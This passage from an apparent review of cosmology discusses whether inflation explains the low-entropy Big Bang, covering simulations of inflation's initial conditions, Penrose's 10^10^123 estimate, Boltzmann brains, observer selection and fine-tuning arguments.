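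Models with a narrower potential fail more easily, because parts of the field drop into the minimum and drag the rest down. Giannadakis, Elley and colleagues (2025), in *A critical value of the inflationary tensor-to-scalar ratio from inhomogeneous inflation*, looked for the width at which this happens in one family of plateau models. They gave the field equal average amounts of kinetic, gradient and potential energy, in waves as long as the simulated box, and started it where a uniform universe would inflate for 100 e-folds. Some region still inflated for at least 60 e-folds if the potential was wider than about 0.02 Planck masses. That width corresponds to a ratio of primordial gravitational waves to density ripples of about 6 × 10^-6, far below the present observational limit. Some lumpy starts lengthened inflation, because steep gradients pushed the field further up the plateau, and one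 run reached 619 e-folds.

In 2023 Garfinkle, Ijjas and Steinhardt reported results that conflict with the optimistic ones. They studied regions that start out strongly curved, which they argued are typical, and found that these regions tend not to inflate. Giannadakis and colleagues, who assume a starting space with no curvature, describe the question as contested.

Shterenberg and colleagues, who include Garfinkle and Steinhardt, later extended the criticism to plateau models. Between the Planck density and the much lower energy of the plateau, the universe expands without accelerating, and spatial differences grow relative to the other terms in the equations. When the simulations began with strong Weyl curvature, either fewer than 60 e-folds of inflation remained once space was smooth, or the field entered the range where quantum jumps dominate. Avoiding both outcomes required two measures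 of Weyl curvature to start below about 10^-8 and 10^-14 of their natural size. The team extrapolated those figures from simulations with higher plateaus. If the figures are right, inflation on a plateau needs a starting condition close to Penrose's Weyl curvature hypothesis.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as failure. Shterenberg and colleagues reject any run that leads to eternal inflation, because they think a theory that allows every outcome predicts nothing. Kofman and colleagues think the same process solves the problem of initial conditions. The starting points also differ. Giannadakis and colleagues begin at the energy of the plateau, so their lumps have no long earlier period in which to grow.

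The use of a periodic box may also affect the results. Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026), in *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, replaced it with a single spherical bump in the inflaton, surrounded by empty, nearly flat space. Bumps narrower than about 2.5 inflationary lengths failed to inflate, and small ones collapsed into black holes. Those wider than about five inflated for nearly 60 e-folds. Brady and colleagues suspect that a periodic box about one inflationary length across favors inflation, because it makes the lumps regular on that scale and ties the average expansion to the average density.

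None of these simulations samples the irregular singularities that Penrose considers typical. Each starts with space that has a regular geometry and is expanding, at least on average. Brady, Baumgarte and Clough know of no basic principle that requires this expansion, and without it inflation would always fail in their setup. A typical beginning in Penrose's sense would have white holes erupting at different times and structure at scales too small for any grid to resolve. The spherical bump cannot contain gravitational waves, and Shterenberg and colleagues varied their starting data along only one direction.

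The choice of lumps is also limited. Baumgarte, Clough and Giblin (2025), in *Restrictions on Initial Conditions in Cosmological Scenarios*, used a simple model to show that a region as wide as the Hubble length (the speed of light divided by the expansion rate) can be at most 27 per cent denser than its surroundings if both expand at the same rate. Below that limit, each lump has two possible geometries whose cosmological horizons have equal entropy, so we cannot use that entropy to judge which is likelier. A simulation in which inflation survives certain lumps does not show what share of phase space those lumps occupy, and Giannadakis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a measure that would define "generic" initial conditions.

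### Does inflation solve the entropy problem?

Patel and Lineweaver (2017), in *Solutions to the Cosmic Initial Entropy Problem without Equilibrium Initial Conditions*, accept Penrose's view that evenly spread matter has low gravitational entropy, and they credit inflation with spreading it evenly. The inflaton's energy cannot clump. When inflation ends, that energy turns into an almost perfectly even bath of particles, which later cools into matter that can clump.

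This accounts for the smooth matter, but it only moves the low entropy to an earlier time. Patel and Lineweaver themselves trace the low entropy to the "even lower" entropy of the inflaton before inflation. They cite an estimate of about 10^12 for the inflaton, compared with Penrose's 10^88 for the radiation. They do not try to explain how the inflaton came to be in that special state. Penrose was asking about this kind of state, so their claim to have solved the problem is too strong.

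Inflation theorists have a better argument against expecting a high-entropy beginning. A gas ends up in the largest macrostate because it has had time to evolve into it. The first state of the universe did not evolve from an earlier one, so statistical mechanics gives no reason to expect it to be in the largest macrostate. If that is right, the tiny phase-space volume Penrose calculated does not make the Big Bang improbable. But the argument also removes much of the original case for inflation. If a special first state needs no explanation, the universe could just as well have begun hot, smooth and flat. Carroll and Tam point out that anyone willing to accept the initial conditions as given would never have had a reason to propose inflation.

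## Observer selection, Boltzmann brains and fine-tuning

The anthropic principle, which says that observers can only find conditions that allow observers, might also explain the special beginning without inflation. Stars, chemistry and evolution all need entropy to have started low. Perhaps most of a much larger reality is in disorder, and we see an ordered beginning because nobody could live anywhere else. Barnes (2012), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life*, compares the principle to a bias in astronomical surveys. Any object we can see at a great distance must be very bright, but that does not explain how a quasar produces so much light. Similarly, the principle explains nothing unless the disordered regions exist too.

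### Life needs far less order

Penrose calls the anthropic principle "virtually no help", even if those regions exist. Life evolved with the help of the second law, so the universe was even more special before life existed. Observers need only the present state, which can arise in far more ways by chance from disorder than from a still more special past.

The universe is also much bigger than we need. In *The Road to Reality*, Penrose doubts that life here requires anything outside our galaxy, but generously allows it an ordered region one tenth as wide as the observable universe. At the same density, such a region has a thousandth of the volume and so a thousandth of the mass. The entropy of a black hole goes as the square of its mass, so the largest entropy this matter could have is a millionth of the original figure:

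10^123 × (1/1000)² = 10^117

A smooth beginning for the small region therefore has a chance of about one in 10^10^117. Such regions are more common than ones like ours by a factor of 10^10^123 divided by 10^10^117. Dividing these numbers subtracts their exponents, and 10^117 is only a millionth of 10^123, so the factor is still roughly 10^10^123. If we were typical observers in a random collection of ordered regions, we should expect to see disorder well within the range of our telescopes.

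Chapter 28 of the book makes a similar comparison with the solar system. A rough calculation shows that producing one inhabited planet required almost none of the order at the Big Bang. The Sun contains about 10^57 baryons. Suppose that assembling the solar system by chance, from a thin gas of the same particles, lowered the entropy by as much as a thousand units per baryon. The total decrease would be 10^60 units, and the probability would be about one in 10^10^60.

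### Boltzmann brains

Ludwig Boltzmann proposed an early version of the anthropic explanation in the 1890s. In a universe that lasts forever in equilibrium, chance fluctuations occasionally lower the entropy, and Boltzmann suggested that we live in one of them. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by ΔS is

P ∝ e^(−ΔS)

so small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones. Arthur Eddington saw that this ruins the proposal, as Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, recount. A fluctuation that produces observers should be barely large enough to do so. Richard Feynman called the fluctuation explanation "ridiculous", according to *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, because it gives no reason for the past to have had lower entropy than the present.

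Penrose applied this reasoning to a region with a tenth of the radius, but it also applies to a galaxy, a planet or a single person. The observer that requires the smallest fluctuation is a Boltzmann brain, a lone brain that forms out of the chaos with a full set of false memories and immediately dissolves. If we are fluctuations, we are almost certainly brains of this kind, and the distant galaxies we seem to see do not exist.

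The problem remains even if the universe had a real Big Bang. If the cosmological constant never changes, the very faint thermal radiation from the horizon of de Sitter space would keep fluctuating forever after the stars had died. Ordinary observers exist for a limited time, so Boltzmann brains would eventually outnumber them.

### Price's loophole

In *Cosmology, Time's Arrow, and That Old Double Standard*, the philosopher Price (1994) accepts Penrose's objection but sees a way around it. Inflation might make a universe the size of ours an "all or nothing" matter, with a large smooth universe appearing whenever the conditions that start inflation occur, and never otherwise. Observers could then find themselves only in large smooth universes. The starting conditions could be extremely rare, provided that some larger background universe lasts long enough for them to occur. Price thinks this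 strategy is viable but dislikes that it requires all the other regions to be real and not just possible.

The loophole would undercut Penrose's scaling. Penrose assumes that inflation enlarges every patch by the same factor, so a smaller universe comes from a smaller and therefore more common patch. But if inflation needs a patch of some minimum size, the final size depends mainly on how long inflation lasts. A universe one tenth as wide needs 2.3 fewer e-folds. Gibbons and Turok's measure multiplies the probability by e^-3 for each additional e-fold, so the smaller universe would be about a thousand times likelier than ours. Penrose's factor is 10^10^123, but their measure omits the irregular beginnings that account for nearly all of his factor.

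Price's condition also requires that observers never arise in any other way. Boltzmann brains violate the condition unless they are much rarer than fluctuations that start inflation. Two groups of physicists have tried to calculate how rare such fluctuations are.

### Can a fluctuation start inflation?

Dyson, Kleban and Susskind (2002), in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treat the space inside our cosmological horizon as a sealed box. Gas that starts in one corner of such a box can form interesting structures as it spreads, and after a time of about e^S the molecules will by chance return to the corner. Our Big Bang might have been a recurrence of this sort.

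The box has about e^(S_Λ) possible states, where S_Λ is the entropy of the horizon. If the system spends equal time in each state, a fluctuation F whose lowest entropy is S_F has the probability

P = exp(S_F − S_Λ)

An inflating region has a small horizon, so its entropy is only about 10^10. Albrecht and Sorbo (2004), in *Can the universe afford inflation?*, compare this with 10^85 for a Big Bang without inflation. By this comparison, inflation is less likely than a Big Bang without it by a factor of exp(10^85). Using Penrose's value of 10^88 would make inflation even less likely.

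This makes an older objection precise. Inflation begins at a lower entropy than an ordinary hot Big Bang, so it seems to need a rarer starting point. William Unruh, and later Hollands and Wald, published the objection, and Albrecht remembers Penrose making it in conversation. It never gained wide acceptance, partly because many physicists expected a full count of the states outside the observed universe to reverse its conclusion.

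The formula is also a problem for the ordinary Big Bang. A universe like ours but with a slightly hotter microwave background has more entropy, so it should be a more likely fluctuation. Dyson and colleagues took this as a failed prediction.

Albrecht and Sorbo think the mistake is to leave out everything outside the inflating patch. They illustrate this with a box of thermal radiation at room temperature, which holds about 5 × 10^8 units of entropy per cubic centimetre. One fluctuation squeezes the radiation from one cubic centimetre in the corner into a cubic millimetre, and another squeezes the radiation from two cubic centimetres into the same cubic millimetre. The second leaves more entropy inside the cubic millimetre, but it is much rarer because it takes twice as much of the box out of equilibrium. The formula has to use the entropy of the whole box, which makes the first fluctuation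 more likely by a factor of e^(5 × 10^8).

A small inflating patch similarly leaves nearly all of de Sitter space undisturbed. A lump of matter in that space shrinks the horizon slightly, which lowers its entropy by about √(S_Λ S_m), where S_m is the entropy of a black hole with the lump's mass. The probability of the lump is therefore

P ≈ exp(−√(S_Λ S_m))

In Albrecht and Sorbo's calculation, a tiny lump forms in this way and then tunnels into an inflating state. The tunnelling changes the exponent by only about 10^10, which is negligible here. The smallest lump for which they fully trust their approximations has an S_m of perhaps 10^5, which corresponds to a mass of about two milligrams. With S_Λ at 3 × 10^122, one can put numbers into the formula:

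| Fluctuation | Size of the negative exponent |
|---|---|
| Two-milligram lump that starts inflation | 5 × 10^63 |
| One-kilogram brain | 3 × 10^69 |
| Big Bang without inflation | 5 × 10^103 |

A smaller exponent means a likelier fluctuation, so inflation is now much more likely than the alternatives. It is more likely even than a single brain, and one inflating patch can produce an enormous number of ordinary observers. If this way of counting is right, it provides what Price's loophole requires.

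But Dyson and colleagues ignored the outside because they follow a principle from work on black holes, which treats the space inside an observer's horizon as a complete physical system. On this view, what seems to lie beyond the horizon is the same set of states described differently, so there is no undisturbed remainder to count. Albrecht and Sorbo instead treat the two sides of the tunnelling process as different states of one larger system. They say that only a better understanding of quantum gravity can decide between the two methods, and that the viability of inflation "hangs in the balance".

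They also doubt that eternal inflation would settle the matter by producing infinitely many new regions to outweigh any improbability at the start. If the horizon principle holds, a larger background universe also has a larger S_Λ, and the chance of starting inflation falls exponentially. The extra volume grows only as a power of the size, too slowly to compensate.

Albrecht and Sorbo, whose calculation favors inflation, still accept Penrose's point that any beginning that gives time a direction must be rare, and that inflation cannot come from completely generic conditions. They explain how such a rare beginning could happen by allowing an immense time for it, which requires a universe already in equilibrium and laws that keep it going for that long.

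### A universe with no maximum entropy

In *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time*, Carroll and Chen (2004) doubt that any theory of fluctuations around equilibrium can avoid Boltzmann brains. They suggest that the universe has no equilibrium to fluctuate from, because its entropy has no upper limit.

Their analogy is a ball on a hill that slopes down forever. The ball comes up the hill, slows, turns round and rolls back down. It is moving at every moment except the turning point, and because the hill has no bottom, nobody would ask why the ball isn't at rest there. If entropy can always increase, then a universe with changing entropy is equally unsurprising.

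In their model, a typical universe evolves from some starting moment by first emptying out into de Sitter space. After a very long time, a quantum fluctuation of the inflaton starts a small patch inflating. Eternal inflation then produces more and more regions, some of which become universes like ours, and the total entropy keeps growing. The same thing happens backwards in time from the starting moment, so entropy increases in both directions, and observers on either side regard that moment as the past.

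*Is the Hypothesis About a Low Entropy Initial State of the Universe* (2016) finds the model attractive, if it works, because it does not need an extremely unlikely initial state. A *Comment on "Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time"* disputes that entropy increases in both directions of time. It argues that each point of a typical starting surface has an arrow of time in only one direction, and that inflation then spreads one of these local arrows over a large region. The comment still calls the general idea very promising.

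The model answers Penrose's question about the Big Bang, but only under several assumptions about quantum gravity. The number of possible states has to be infinite, which Dyson and colleagues deny for the region inside a horizon. Empty space also has to start inflating as the usual calculations suggest. And because the model's universe lasts forever, it produces infinitely many Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers, so the claim that ordinary observers are typical requires a measure.

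Carroll and colleagues have since explored the opposite assumption, that the quantum universe has a finite number of states. Such a universe normally returns close to its starting state only after an immense time, most of which it spends in equilibrium, producing Boltzmann brains. But if all the differences between its energy levels are whole multiples of one small unit, it repeats exactly, and much sooner. The Big Bang can then recur before many brains have formed. This still depends on a particular choice of energy levels and a very low-entropy starting state, so it does not explain why the beginning was special.

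### Is a theory with many Boltzmann brains unacceptable?

Physicists often reject theories that predict that most observers are Boltzmann brains, but they disagree about why, and some now doubt that they should. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) sets out the usual reasoning and argues against it. By this reasoning, if you know only the laws of physics and your present data, entropy was probably higher in the past and will probably be higher in the future, so your records of a more ordered past are probably false. If the universe also lasts forever in equilibrium, fluctuations will reproduce your exact data infinitely many times.

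Carroll (2017) argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that no observation could rule out such a theory, because it predicts brains with exactly the same data as ours. However, we believe the theory because of telescopes, experiments and textbooks, and if it is true, our memories of them are probably random noise and give us no reason to believe it. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed."

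Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees with Carroll that theories dominated by Boltzmann brains are cognitively unstable, but thinks ordinary probability theory is enough to reject them. Most brains that form by chance would have jumbled impressions, so a theory in which they dominate gives a low probability to coherent observations like ours, which counts against the theory. This argument works if one compares all possible observations. Carroll is worried about the brains whose data match ours, and he does not think a choice of probabilities over observers can remove them.

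Others question the step from "most observers with my data are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably one". *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that physics alone does not justify this step, which also requires assuming that one is a typical member of the group. Under algorithmic idealism, a person is a pattern of information with no location in any particular world, and what the person experiences next depends on which continuation of the pattern is simplest, so the number of copies makes no difference. McQueen and Müller debate this view in *Realism about the external world* (2026). Müller defends it, while McQueen, who believes in an external physical world, objects to both the framework and its solution of the Boltzmann brain problem. They leave the verdict to the reader. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland start from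 a theory of prediction that favors short computer programs, and they also see no reason to judge a cosmological model by how many Boltzmann brains it contains.

Penrose's scaling argument also assumes that we are typical observers. Without that assumption, the fact that most observers in a multiverse would see a smaller ordered region than we do is no evidence against the multiverse. But the multiverse then no longer predicts what we should see, and guarantees only that some observer sees what we do.

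### Design, a multiverse or an unknown law

Penrose's number also appears in arguments about fine-tuning. Barnes defines fine-tuning as the claim that only a very small share of the possible laws, constants and initial conditions would allow life to evolve. Some people explain fine-tuning by a creator who wanted life, and others by a multiverse with so many different universes that a few were bound to be habitable. Penrose's drawing of the Creator with a pin makes the number look like evidence for design.

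Penrose's number measures how special the Big Bang was, and life needed only a small part of that specialness. The number is therefore a problem for observer selection and also poor evidence that the universe was designed for life. A creator who wanted only living things could have produced them with a precision of one part in 10^10^117 or much less. A creator might have wanted a vast and orderly universe for other reasons, but the number doesn't indicate what those would be.

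In his review, Barnes defends the claim of fine-tuning but does not argue for design. He responds to the physicist Victor Stenger, who held that the early universe had the largest entropy possible for its size and that expansion later made room for more. Stenger applied the black-hole entropy formula to a region one Planck length across. Barnes replies that our universe would need about 10^90 such regions, all starting to expand within a hundred-thousandth of the Planck time of each other. Stenger had assumed the uniformity that needs explaining.

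Barnes then uses Penrose's number against the multiverse. If small ordered regions are more common than large ones, then for every observer who sees a universe like ours, 10^10^123 see one ten times smaller. He thinks this applies to most proposed ways of making a multiverse. Like Penrose's argument, his fails if inflation produces large universes as easily as small ones.

*The Arrow Of Time In The Landscape* (McInnes, 2007) compares Penrose's figure of 10^10^123 with the number of kinds of universe that string theory seems to allow, about 10^500, each with its own physical constants. Some physicists hope this variety explains the tiny value of the cosmological constant, which is around 10^-120 in Planck units. With 10^500 attempts, a chance of one in 10^120 is no obstacle. But dividing 10^10^123 by 10^500 leaves it practically unchanged, so a universe picked at random from this collection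 would almost certainly lack the required low-entropy beginning. This argument is decisive if each kind of universe gets only one attempt, but weaker against eternal inflation, which has no limit on the number of attempts.

McInnes concludes that the special beginning must have a cause other than luck. He proposes that new universes inherit their arrow of time from the ones they branch off from, so only the original universe needs an explanation. If its first moment had the shape of a torus (the three-dimensional version of a doughnut's surface), theorems in geometry imply that it could not have been irregular, and the inflaton would also have started out smooth. This explanation requires an assumption about shape instead of an enormous coincidence, but nobody has shown that the universe began as a torus.

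Penrose also takes the number as a sign of an unknown law, and his Weyl curvature hypothesis is an attempt to state what that law requires. If a law fixed the initial state, the state was not a matter of chance, and 10^10^123 is only the number of alternatives the law excludes. Price notes that the same reasoning would support a law that makes every singularity smooth, including those at the end of a collapse, but Penrose's law would apply in only one direction of time. Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, object that nothing else in physics gives us a reason to expect laws that distinguish so strongly between past and future.
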